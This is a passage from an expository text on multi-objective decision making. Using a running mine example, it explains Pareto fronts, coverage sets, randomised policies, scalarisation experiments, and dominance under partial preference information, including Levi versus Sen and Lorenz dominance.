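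Evolutionary algorithms deal with this by improving a whole population of solutions. In NSGA-II, a widely used method that Deb helped develop, each round starts with N solutions and creates N more by recombining and altering them. The algorithm sorts all 2N into layers. The first layer contains the undominated solutions, the second contains those that become undominated once the first is removed, and so on. It fills the N places for the next round layer by layer. If only part of a layer fits, it keeps the solutions in that layer that are furthest from their neighbours. Deb ran it with 100 solutions for 250 rounds on two test problems, one with a front that curves the wrong way for weighted sums and one with a front in several pieces. Both times it reached the front and spread out well along it. Deb cautions that such methods are heuristics, so they may miss the exact Pareto-optimal points.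 On a new problem with an unknown front, the user can't be sure how close the result is.

Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, offer a method with such a guarantee, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). The team, which includes Roijers, justifies the front on utility-based grounds, as relevant to decision makers with monotonically increasing utility functions. They mainly target deterministic policies that can depend on the past. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier algorithm produced a Pareto front of such policies for multi-objective Markov decision processes in general.

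IPRO repeatedly calls a solver, which the paper terms a *Pareto oracle*. Given a reference point, the solver returns a weakly Pareto-optimal policy that is better than the point on every objective, or reports that there is none. Applied to the mine without coin tosses, the method would run as follows:

1. Maximising each mineral separately gives A at (8,1) and C at (1,8). The lowest yield of either mineral is 1, so any other policy on the front lies in the box between (1,1) and (8,8). The corner (8,8) is 7 away from both A and C on one of the minerals, so no missing policy can differ from the nearest known one by more than 7 on either mineral.
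2. The solver looks for a policy better than (1,1) on both minerals and returns B at (4,4). Nothing can beat B on both minerals, since the solver would then not have returned it. Any missing policy must now lie below (8,4) or (4,8), and the largest possible error falls to 3.
3. The solver looks for a policy better than (4,1) on both minerals and finds none. It finds none better than (1,4) either. That closes both remaining regions, and the error is zero.

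The user sets a tolerance, and the method stops once every vector on the true front is certain to be within that distance of a known vector on every objective. Röpke and colleagues prove that this takes a finite number of rounds for any tolerance above zero. With a tolerance of zero, the method converges to the exact front with probability 1, though possibly only in the limit. It can also stop early and still give a valid bound on what it may have missed.

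The number of rounds depends heavily on the number of objectives. If the range of objective j spans N<sub>j</sub> steps of the tolerance, rounded up, the method needs at most

$$\prod_{j} N_j - \prod_{j} (N_j - 1)$$

rounds. With ten steps per objective, the limit is 19 rounds for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. These are worst cases, but each round means solving a separate constrained learning problem.

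The guarantee also assumes that the solver is always right, but solvers based on neural networks can make mistakes. Röpke and colleagues therefore added a procedure that corrects earlier results when the method finds a new policy in a region it had already ruled out. But if the solver wrongly classifies a region as empty and no later result contradicts this, the policies there stay missing and the error bound is wrong. In the team's experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that make stronger assumptions about the front or the environment.

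## Which solution set follows from which assumptions

Finding a whole Pareto front can take a lot of computation, so it helps to know when a decision maker needs all of it. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues derived the answer from three questions:

- Does the decision maker need one policy or several? One is enough if the analyst knows the scalarisation function before the search.
- Is the function a weighted sum, or could it be any increasing function?
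- May a policy make random choices?

Their answers apply to a decision maker who judges a policy by its average outcomes. Some of them change for a decision maker who scores each season's outcome separately.

### Weighted sums

Suppose the mining company adds up the two minerals at market prices but doesn't know the prices yet. Let w be the weight on the first mineral, which leaves 1 − w for the second. The four policies then score

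$$A: 1 + 7w, \qquad B: 4, \qquad C: 8 - 7w, \qquad D: 3.$$

A's score rises with w and C's falls, and both are 4.5 at w = 0.5. A scores at least 4.5 when w is above 0.5, and C does when w is below it. So whatever the prices turn out to be, A or C beats B by at least half a point. Together, A and C form a *convex coverage set*, which is a coverage set for the family of weighted sums.

If B yielded (5,5), it would score 5 at every weight and be the best policy for any w between 3/7 and 4/7, so it would belong in the set. B is excluded because its actual yields, (4,4), lie inside the straight line from (8,1) to (1,8), whereas (5,5) lies outside it. Researchers call a front that bends inwards, as this one does at B, *non-convex*. Maximising a weighted sum never selects the policies in the bend.

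The policies in a convex coverage set can be simple. Fixing the weights turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with a single reward. With finitely many states and actions, such a process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and *stationary*, meaning that its actions depend only on the current state, not on the date or earlier events. This holds for any weights, so a set of deterministic stationary policies is enough, even if the company would also accept policies that use chance or memory. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a finite set covers infinitely many weights.

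The analyst doesn't have to try all those weights either. Solving the problem at w = 1 gives A, and at w = 0 it gives C. Each policy's score is a straight line in w, so a missing policy that beat both A and C at any weight would also beat them at w = 0.5, where their lines cross. One more run at that weight finds no policy scoring above 4.5, so the search can stop. The Optimistic Linear Support algorithm repeats this check at each new crossing. Hayes and colleagues trace the algorithm back to work on decision processes with hidden states.

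The connection with hidden states dates from a 1980 paper by White and Kim. In their translation, only one objective counts, but the decision maker never finds out which. A weight of 0.7 on the first mineral becomes a 70% belief that this mineral is the one that counts.

### Any increasing function, without randomising

If the company knows only that its function is strictly increasing, and it rules out coin tosses, the analyst has to offer the whole Pareto front, apart from duplicates. The proof has two parts.

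A policy off the Pareto front is never optimal under a strictly increasing utility function, because the function gives a higher score to any policy that dominates it.

The other half is that every policy on the front is optimal for some strictly increasing function. Roijers and colleagues take this result from a 2010 paper by Perny and Weng, which uses the Tchebycheff function. As before, the score depends mainly on the largest weighted shortfall from a target, with a small correction controlled by ε. With a target of (8,8), equal weights and ε = 0.01, B comes out on top:

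| Policy | Shortfalls | Largest weighted shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 7 | 3.5 | −3.535 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 2 | −2.04 |
| C | 7 and 0 | 3.5 | −3.535 |
| D | 5 and 5 | 2.5 | −2.55 |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has the highest score (−0.707), and swapping the weights puts C first.

The same construction works for any finite list of value vectors. Take a policy on the front with value vector **v**, and a target **p** that is higher than every available vector on every objective. Choose the weights

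$$w_i = \frac{c}{p_i - v_i},$$

where c is the number that makes them add up to 1. The weighted shortfall of **v** is then exactly c on every objective. Any different available vector must be lower than **v** on at least one objective, since it would otherwise dominate **v**, and its weighted shortfall on that objective is more than c. So **v** has the smallest maximum shortfall, and the term with ε doesn't change the winner if ε is small enough.

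If there are infinitely many value vectors, a single ε may not be small enough for all of them, but a cruder function works. Suppose a buyer pays 1 for each thousand tonnes of either mineral, plus a bonus of 100 if the average haul is at least four thousand tonnes of each. This function is strictly increasing, and it gives B a score of 108, A and C 9 each, and D 6. The same method works for any other policy on the front if the bonus thresholds equal that policy's yields. No other policy dominates it, so only policies with the same yields can also earn the bonus, and a large enough bonus gives it the highest score.

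Together, the two halves show that the company can safely drop every policy that is not on the front, but can drop one on the front only if it keeps another with the same value vector. The solution is therefore a *Pareto coverage set*, as it was for the reservoir, but here the front is derived instead of assumed. If the company knew more about its function, it might be able to drop some of the remaining policies too. In 2013, however, Roijers and colleagues knew of no planning method that had exploited any property of the function other than linearity.

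A Pareto coverage set also works for utility functions that never fall when an objective improves but don't always rise, because at least one policy in the set always ties for best. An owner who looks only at the smaller amount has such a function. These functions are common in planning under uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the result under each possible model of the world as a separate objective, so scoring a policy by its lowest result means planning for the worst case.

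### Policies that need a memory

The front depends on which policies are available, and it is easy to overlook the non-stationary ones. Roijers and colleagues show this with an example adapted from White's 1982 paper. The process has one state, an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9. At each step the decision maker picks one of three actions, with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1).

A deterministic stationary policy has to repeat the same action forever, because the state never changes. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the three stationary policies are worth (30,0), (0,30) and (10,10). None of them dominates another. But a decision maker who alternates between the first two actions, beginning with (3,0), gets

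$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\; \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right) = \left(\frac{3}{0.19},\; \frac{2.7}{0.19}\right) \approx (15.8,\ 14.2),$$

which dominates (10,10).

Alternating has this advantage whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, it yields about (3.6, 1.4) against (1.7, 1.7) for repeating the third action, so neither dominates. Alternating delays the second objective's first reward by a step, and such heavy discounting then reduces that objective's total below what repeating the third action yields.

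A policy that alternates must track whether the current step is odd or even, so it is non-stationary. An analyst who considers only stationary policies would tell the decision maker that (10,10) is on the front, although nobody with a strictly increasing utility function should accept it. Without randomisation, a Pareto coverage set must therefore include non-stationary policies as well.

This can make the set far larger. In White's example, any schedule that uses only the first two actions has a value vector whose two entries add up to 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts for less than all later steps combined, so for every split of the 30, some schedule achieves it exactly. A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies is then infinite, while a convex coverage set needs only two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second.

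### What a coin toss changes

Suppose the company is willing to choose between A and C at random at the start of the season, with probability p for A. The mixture policy's value vector is

$$p\,(8,1) + (1-p)\,(1,8) = (1+7p,\; 8-7p).$$

At p = 0.5 this is (4.5,4.5), which dominates B, as does every other mixture with p between 3/7 and 4/7. B is therefore no longer on the front, which is now the straight line from (8,1) to (1,8). This line contains infinitely many value vectors, but the company can reach all of them by mixing A and C.

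The best odds depend on the scalarisation function. An owner who multiplies the two amounts should toss a fair coin, as shown earlier. If the owner instead multiplies the square of the first amount by the second, the best choice is p = 5/7, which yields (6,3) and a score of 108. A and B score 64 each.

Randomising can also replace memory. In White's example, a decision maker who commits to the first action with probability 0.526 and otherwise to the second gets the same average totals as one who alternates between them.

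In general, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set generate the whole front. Roijers and colleagues credit this result to a 2009 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley and others. For finitely many states and actions, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A mixture's value vector lies on the straight line between the vectors of the policies it mixes. The set of attainable vectors therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which makes it *convex*.
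2. Take any policy on the front. Since the attainable set is convex, there is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) that touches the set at this policy's vector and has the rest of the set on one side. The slope of the line gives weights for which the policy maximises the weighted sum.
3. The points where the line touches the set are the corners that are best for these weights, along with all mixtures of those corners. Every such corner is the only best vector for some other choice of weights, so the convex coverage set must include it.
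4. The policy's value vector is therefore a mixture of vectors from the convex coverage set.

In the mine example, the two amounts add up to 9 at every point on the line. The line corresponds to equal weights, and it touches the attainable set at A, C and every point between them.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes the attainable set for discounted rewards as a convex *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and shows that deterministic policies can reach all its corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for long-run average costs. They add that, with K objectives, the optimal policy for a strictly increasing function needs to mix at most K deterministic policies. The front consists of faces with at most K − 1 dimensions, and any point on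 such a face is a mixture of at most K of its corners. With two minerals, the company needs to mix at most two policies.

They also show that the decision maker can reach any point on an edge of the front by randomising in only one state, because the deterministic policies at the two ends of the edge differ only in that state. A dispatcher who wants a compromise between two such policies could follow a fixed rule everywhere except at one junction, and choose at random there. The odds used at the junction generally differ from those needed to get the same compromise by picking one of the two policies at random at the start, because they depend on how often each policy visits the junction.

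Sources appear to disagree about whether weighted sums can find the whole front once randomisation is possible. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) says that they can, while Luo and Pappas say that trying all the weights is not enough. Ties explain much of the difference. The policy worth (4.5, 4.5) maximises the equally weighted sum, but so do A, C and all their other mixtures, so a solver with equal weights may return A. Every policy on the front is therefore optimal for some weights, but an analyst who wants a particular compromise still has to work out the mixture.

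### The theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell

The weighted sums defined earlier give every objective a positive weight, but a line that touches the attainable set may give some objective a weight of zero. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell addressed this problem in *Admissible points of convex sets* (1953). They showed that if a convex set is closed (it includes its edges) and bounded (it doesn't extend to infinity), every undominated point either maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights or is the limit of points that do. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB theorems*, give the economic interpretation, in which the weights are prices and every optimal allocation of goods can be approximated by allocations that strictly positive prices support.

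A disc shows why the theorem has to mention limits. Suppose the attainable vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around (0,0). The point (1,0) is undominated, because no other point reaches 1 on the first objective. But any positive weight on the second objective moves the best point up the circle from (1,0). With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the best point is about (0.99995, 0.0101). It gets closer to (1,0) as the second weight shrinks, but doesn't reach it while that weight is positive.

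Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, point out that the converse of the theorem fails when there are more than two objectives, since a limit of such points may be dominated. They replace the limit with an exact test that maximises a weighted sum in each of several rounds. Each round after the first considers only the points that tied for best in the previous round, and the last round puts positive weight on every objective. A point is undominated if and only if it survives every round for some choice of weights. The point (1,0) passes because it alone is best when only the first objective counts.

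For a polytope, limits are unnecessary. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020), a version of the same paper with a different title, gives a short argument from the 1953 theorem. The points that maximise some strictly positive weighted sum make up whole faces. A polytope has finitely many faces, and each includes its own boundary, so a limit of these points is always another such point. This justifies using positive weights in the proof about mixtures. With infinitely many states or actions, however, the attainable set may be round like the disc, and mixtures from a convex coverage set may come arbitrarily close to some front policy without reaching it.

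Convexity also affects the shape of the front. Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof of the theorem and used it to show that the front of a closed convex set can be shrunk continuously to a single point, so it can't consist of separate pieces. For example, the three isolated vectors of A, B and C become one unbroken line when the company accepts coin tosses.

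Functions other than weighted sums can also account for every point of such a front. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024) prove in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* that, for convex problems, standard utility functions from economics can recover any Pareto-optimal point. One of these is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the gains over some reference level. The owner who squares the first amount and multiplies it by the second is using a Cobb-Douglas function.

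### The resulting table

The answers to the three questions give the following taxonomy, with the solution for the mine in brackets. In the rows for one policy, the example weighted sum gives the first mineral a weight of 0.7, and the example of another increasing function is multiplication.

| Function | Policies needed | No randomising | Randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One | One deterministic stationary policy (A) | The same (A) |
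| Weighted sum | Several | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies (A, C) | The same (A, C) |
| Any increasing function | One | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary (B) | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies (fair coin toss between A and C) |
| Any increasing function | Several | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, possibly non-stationary (A, B, C) | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed (A, C) |

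The rows for one policy assume that an optimal policy exists, which is not true of every increasing function.

Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept for problems with several objectives, but only one cell of this table requires a Pareto coverage set. That cell is for a decision maker who needs several policies, may have any increasing function and doesn't allow randomisation. Roijers and colleagues, who drew this conclusion, call it surprising and thought nobody had stated it explicitly before.

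This conclusion counts most strongly against the axiomatic approach when utility is a weighted sum. If the company is certain to sell both minerals at market prices, an analyst has no reason to include B. Listing the whole front is still safe because it includes A and C, but finding B takes computation, and a large problem may have thousands of policies like it.

The argument is weaker for the cell that allows any increasing function and randomisation. The Pareto front is still the undominated set, because each mixture of A and C is the best policy for some strictly increasing function. A and C alone are not a coverage set for that family, because an owner who multiplies the two amounts needs the coin toss between A and C. A convex coverage set "suffices" here only because the decision maker can build the missing policies from it. A supporter of the axiomatic approach can therefore reply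 that the front was the right answer and that the convex coverage set is an efficient way to store it.

The number of cells also doesn't indicate how many real problems fall into each. Roijers and colleagues think that most applications give no reason to exclude random policies in advance, but they make an exception for medicine, where it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Someone who runs the mine for a single season may also object to coin tosses, because they will get either (8,1) or (1,8), never the average of (4.5,4.5) that made the mixture better than B.

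The taxonomy thus shows that the front is not always the set to compute. In the cells that call for a different set, the front is at worst larger than necessary.

### What weighted sums miss in practice

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested learning algorithms that rely on scalarisation functions to see how much of the Pareto front they find. One of the two test problems was Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures on a grid. More valuable treasures are further away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, so the front has ten policies, and it bends inwards along its whole length.

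They used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines the estimates with a scalarisation function to choose each action. One variant used weighted sums, and another used the Chebyshev function (also spelled Tchebycheff) without the small extra term. For each variant, they trained one policy at each of 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 time steps each. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which looks for many undominated policies in a single run. They repeated everything with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

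| Method | Front policies found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 2 |
| Chebyshev function | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

The result for weighted sums matches the theory. The 11 settings produced only the nearest and furthest treasures, which are the two ends of the front. With rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, their values are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), where the first number is the treasure and the second is the time penalty.

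Shah and Jeewa count the eight missing policies as a failure of the method, but under the taxonomy this depends on the decision maker. Missing them is no loss to someone who scores policies by a weighted sum, or to someone who accepts random choices and judges by averages. To illustrate the second case, the one policy that Pareto Q-learning missed is worth (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that heads for the furthest treasure with a probability of about 0.85, and otherwise for the nearest, has the same average time penalty and collects treasure worth 15.9 on average. The eight policies are a loss only to someone who might have a nonlinear utility function and won't randomise, which is the case that requires a Pareto coverage set.

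The Chebyshev result is harder to explain by theory alone, because each policy on the front maximises some Chebyshev function. In an earlier experiment on the same benchmark, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also found two policies with weighted sums, but eight with the Chebyshev function. The theorem is about choosing the best complete policy, whereas both experiments applied the function to the estimates for individual actions. Since a nonlinear function isn't additive, choosing the best-scoring action at every step need not produce the best-scoring policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this kind of learning, and results can vary with the training set-up.

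A limited choice of weights can also leave gaps. Van Moffaert and colleagues found that their Chebyshev learner almost never chose the treasure worth 24, because a treasure worth 50 was only one step further. They concluded that a spacing of 0.1 between weights was too coarse to single out the smaller treasure.

Weighted sums did better on the other test problem, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. Shah and Jeewa trained 64 weight settings for each function. Their table lists 12 undominated solutions for weighted sums and 9 for the Chebyshev function, although their text gives 14 and 11. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states and actions. Nobody knows the true front of this problem, so the counts don't show how much either function missed. Van Moffaert and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a three-objective problem in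 which a weak car must escape a valley. There, 64 weight settings produced 25 undominated policies with weighted sums and 38 with the Chebyshev function, out of 470 on the known front.

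## When the scalarisation function is partly known

An analyst may know more about the scalarisation function than that it is increasing, without knowing it exactly. A company may not know next season's prices but be confident that the first mineral will sell for more than the second. A council that funds several districts may want only to avoid a very uneven result. The definitions of the undominated set and the coverage set apply to any admissible family of functions, so the analyst can use such knowledge by removing the functions it rules out. Roijers and colleagues allow for this when they describe decision support as computing a solution set from the known constraints on the function and its weights, although their taxonomy has no row for this case.

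### Bounds on the weights

Suppose the mining company will again use a weighted sum, with a weight w on the first mineral. The four policies score as follows:

| Policy | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8,1) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| B (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (1,8) | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| D (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the company knows that w will be between 0.6 and 0.8, it needs only policy A. Each score is a straight line in w, so A's lowest score in this range is 5.2, and no other policy scores above 4. The company can start digging without waiting for the exact price.

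If w will be between 0.4 and 0.6, the analyst can drop D, because every other policy beats it throughout that range. As before, B is never the best policy, because A or C always scores at least 4.5. But neither of them beats B at every weight, since A scores only 3.8 at w = 0.4 and C also falls below B at w = 0.6. The company can therefore be sure that B is not the best choice, but it can't name a policy that is certain to be better.

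### Two tests for keeping a policy

An analyst could keep every policy that no single rival beats across the whole family, or only those that are optimal for some function in it. Write M(Π) for the first set. The second is the undominated set U(Π) from before. In symbols,

$$\pi \in M(\Pi) \iff \text{for every } \pi' \in \Pi, \text{ some } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ has } f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}),$$

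$$\pi \in U(\Pi) \iff \text{some } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ has } f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \text{ for every } \pi' \in \Pi.$$

The two conditions differ only in the order of "for every" and "some". M(Π) allows a different function for each comparison between a policy and another, as with B, where w = 0.4 is used against A and w = 0.6 against C, whereas U(Π) requires one function that works for all the comparisons. Every policy in U(Π) is therefore also in M(Π), but the converse does not always hold.

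Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, separated two questions. The first is whether the known preferences imply that one outcome is better than another. The second is whether an outcome is *potentially optimal*, meaning that some utility function consistent with those preferences ranks it first. Hazen analysed additive and multiplicative utility functions with unknown scaling constants and applied the methods to a well-known nuclear siting study. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for checking both properties when the function is a weighted sum and the weights satisfy any set of linear constraints, such as "the first weight is at least twice the second".

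For the mine without coin tosses, the tests give these results:

| What the analyst knows | No single rival always beats it | Best for some function |
|---|---|---|
| Function is strictly increasing | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, any positive weights | A, B, C | A, C |
| Weighted sum, w from 0.4 to 0.6 | A, B, C | A, C |
| Weighted sum, w from 0.6 to 0.8 | A | A |

In the second row, the pairwise test returns the whole Pareto front, as it would for any problem, because one policy scores higher than another at all positive weights only if it Pareto-dominates the other. So an analyst who compares policies two at a time will arrive at the axiomatic answer even if they know that the company uses a weighted sum. Part of the disagreement between the two approaches is therefore about which test to apply, not about what the analyst knows.

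### Levi's case for potential optimality

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the stricter test, first for people who are unsure of their probabilities and then for people whose values conflict. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006), two leaders must agree on what to do about a war. George prefers staying the course to withdrawing in phases, and prefers withdrawing in phases to leaving at once. Tony has the opposite ranking. Levi scores each man's favourite as 1 and his least favourite as 0. If phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, no weighted average of their scores can rank it first, because its average is below 0.5 and at least one of the other two options always averages 0.5 or more. Levi calls such an option "second worst" and holds that a rational agent may not choose it.

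Policy B is second worst in this sense. If we rescale the scores at w = 0.6 so that A gets 1 and C gets 0, B gets 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. B gets the same score at w = 0.4, where C gets 1 and A gets 0.

Levi calls an option *E-admissible* if it is best on at least one permissible view. He considers the pairwise test too permissive because it would allow phased withdrawal however close it came to the bottom of both rankings. For the mine, the argument is that choosing B leaves the company at least half a point worse off, whatever the true weight is.

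The stricter test depends on which views count as permissible. Suppose a manager hesitates between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and B yields (5,5) instead of (4,4). At each of these weights B scores 5 and some other policy scores 5.2, but B is the best policy at w = 0.5. Levi thinks that someone who treats two views as permissible should treat their weighted averages as permissible too, because excluding the averages would take a further commitment that nothing supports. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish accept E-admissibility but not this requirement. An analyst is safer including the averages unless only two prices are possible.

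E-admissibility also has an awkward consequence, which Levi accepts. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, the company may choose B when the only alternative is A or when the only alternative is C, but not when both are available. This violates *property γ*, a consistency condition which requires that an option chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from the two combined. The pairwise test satisfies the condition, because if no rival in either set always beats a policy, no rival in the combined set does either.

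### Sen's case for the pairwise test

The economist Amartya Sen defends choosing an option when no other is known to be better. *Reason and Justice* (Sen, 2016) calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other and *maximal* if no other is better. When some pairs remain unranked, an option can be maximal without being optimal. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. Unlike starving, choosing either haystack would have been sensible, even though one may well have been larger.

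Some pairs may stay unranked because the values can't be compared. Others are unranked only for now, because information is missing or the chooser is still thinking. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. A company that must hire its crews before it knows prices is in this position. It can't identify a policy better than B, so B is maximal.

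*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) objects that being maximal is not enough to justify a choice. Its main example is a mother forced by a concentration camp guard to choose which of her two children will live. Neither option ranks above the other, so both are maximal, and on Sen's view she would have a rationally justified choice, which the paper finds hard to accept. The objection has less force against an analyst who uses maximality to decide which policies to list, since listing a policy doesn't imply that anyone would be justified in choosing it.

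If the company learns the weight before choosing, B is useless, because A or C will be better. If it has to choose first, B has the highest guaranteed score, at 4 against 3.8 for A and C. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a very similar example. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. If the event's probability is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the certain payment never has the highest expected value, but it has the best worst case, because either bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25.

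Only a company that judges policies by their worst case has this reason to keep B. Such a company maximises the lowest of the weighted sums with w between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a different function from any one of those sums and should have been in the family. A company that averages over the possible weights will never choose B, because averaging the scores gives the same result as using the average weight, which also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Schervish and colleagues add that worst-case rules can lead to incoherent plans when decisions are made in sequence.

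The two tests agree if the company allows coin tosses. A fair toss between A and C scores 4.5 at every weight, which always beats B, so B fails the pairwise test too. Schervish and colleagues credit the general result to the statistician Peter Walley. It requires that the set of options include all mixtures, and that the range of weights have no gaps and include its end points. They also construct a case with part of the boundary missing, in which an option is never best but no mixture beats it at every weight. With ordinary bounds on weights, the choice between Levi's test and Sen's matters only to those who refuse to randomise.

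### Putting trade-offs into the dominance relation

The axiomatic approach can also use partial knowledge. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if the difference between them contains a gain and no losses. The difference between B and D, (1,1), meets this condition, but the difference between A and B, (4,−3), does not. The differences that meet it form a *cone*, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. An analyst who knows more about the decision maker can add more differences to the cone. *Cone convexity, cone extreme points, and nondominated solutions in decision problems* (Yu, 1974) studied solutions that are undominated in this more general sense. Researchers in vector optimisation now treat Pareto dominance as one of many orderings defined by cones.

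Suppose the company says it would accept a loss of three thousand tonnes of the second mineral for a gain of four thousand of the first. The analyst adds (4,−3) to the cone, together with its positive multiples and everything obtained by adding these to ordinary gains. A now dominates B, and the front shrinks to A and C. C stays because moving from C to A would gain seven thousand tonnes of the first mineral but lose seven thousand of the second, which is a worse rate than the company has agreed to. If the company would accept a loss of four thousand tonnes of the second for a gain of three thousand of the first, A dominates C as well and is the only policy left.

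Noghin's school narrows the front with statements of this kind and calls each one an *information quantum*. *Reducing the Pareto set based on setpoint information* (2011) covers statements that trade whole groups of objectives against each other. *Completeness Property of Information Quanta* (Noghin, 2018) shows that, for finitely many value vectors, such statements can identify the decision maker's undominated vectors exactly. Unlike the Edgeworth–Pareto principle, this method assumes that preferences stay the same when vectors are scaled or shifted, so it could discard the best policy for the owner who multiplies the two amounts.

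Cones and weight bounds express the same information. A company that would accept the difference (4,−3) must have 4w − 3(1 − w) > 0, so w > 3/7. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) uses this correspondence to avoid asking people for weights. Most people can say which of two films they preferred, but not how much they care about costume design. Each comparison puts a linear constraint on the weights, and the constraints together determine which other comparisons follow. This can spare people many questions, since the paper's utility functions have a separate coefficient for every combination of attributes, or 1,023 for ten attributes.

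People's statements can also contradict one another. If the company would give up four of the second mineral for three of the first, and also four of the first for three of the second, making both trades leaves it with one less of each, so no positive weights fit both statements. An algorithm can detect this easily, but Ha and Haddawy leave open how to find out which statement is mistaken.

Even with a cone, the axiomatic approach compares a policy with one rival at a time, so it amounts to the pairwise test. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, the company gives up two of the second mineral only for at least three of the first. Switching from B to A gains only four of the first for three of the second, which is a worse rate, so B stays on the list. Ha and Haddawy's paper gives two conditions for potential optimality and calls them equivalent, but B meets the first and fails the second. The first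 applies to B's difference from each rival separately, as in the pairwise test. B differs from A by (−4,3) and from C by (3,−4), and neither difference is a loss at every weight. The second condition also applies to sums of these differences, and (−4,3) plus (3,−4) is (−1,−1), a loss of both minerals. Adding the two differences has the same effect as comparing B with the fair coin toss between A and C.

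### Fairness as partial knowledge

Sometimes the decision maker has no view about weights but wants an even result. Suppose two villages live off the mine, one from each mineral, and a tonne is worth the same to either. The owner cares equally about both and prefers a more even split of the total.

Economists state this preference as the *transfer principle*, which holds that moving some benefit from a better-off party to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of (14,6), which becomes (10,10) after a transfer of 4. The principle is more useful when combined with Pareto dominance. No transfer turns (12,9) into (11,11), because the totals differ, but a transfer of 1 gives (11,10), which (11,11)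 dominates.

*Lorenz dominance* captures all such chains of steps in one test. Sort each value vector from smallest to largest and replace its entries with running totals:

$$L(\mathbf{V}) = \left(V_{(1)},\; V_{(1)} + V_{(2)},\; \dots,\; V_{(1)} + \dots + V_{(n)}\right),$$

where V<sub>(1)</sub> is the smallest entry, V<sub>(2)</sub> the next smallest, and so on. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. The running totals for the mine are (1,9) for both A and C, (4,8) for B and (3,6) for D. B dominates D, as before, but neither A nor B dominates the other. B gives the worse-off village three thousand tonnes more, but produces a thousand fewer in total, and the transfer principle doesn't say how much output the owner would sacrifice for equality.

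So fairness alone doesn't shorten this list, but it makes A and C interchangeable, so A and B are enough for a coverage set. Both belong in it because either can be better, depending on how the owner weighs fairness. For example, an owner might score a policy by the total plus k times the smaller amount, with k above zero. A then gets 9 + k and B gets 8 + 4k, so B is better if k is above 1/3 and A is better if k is below it.

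In other problems the reduction is very large. Perny and colleagues describe a process with ten successive choices and 1,024 Pareto-optimal value vectors, each with components that sum to 1,023. Only (511,512) and (512,511) are Lorenz-optimal. But in a variant where each unit gained by the worse-off party takes two units from the other party, all 512 value vectors are Lorenz-optimal, because greater equality always lowers the total.

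Lorenz dominance also has the disadvantage that, unlike the Pareto front, it depends on the units used for each objective. Recording the first mineral in hundreds of tonnes would change which village looked worse off. Lorenz dominance suits objectives that measure the same kind of benefit for different people, but it would make little sense for the price and top speed of a car.

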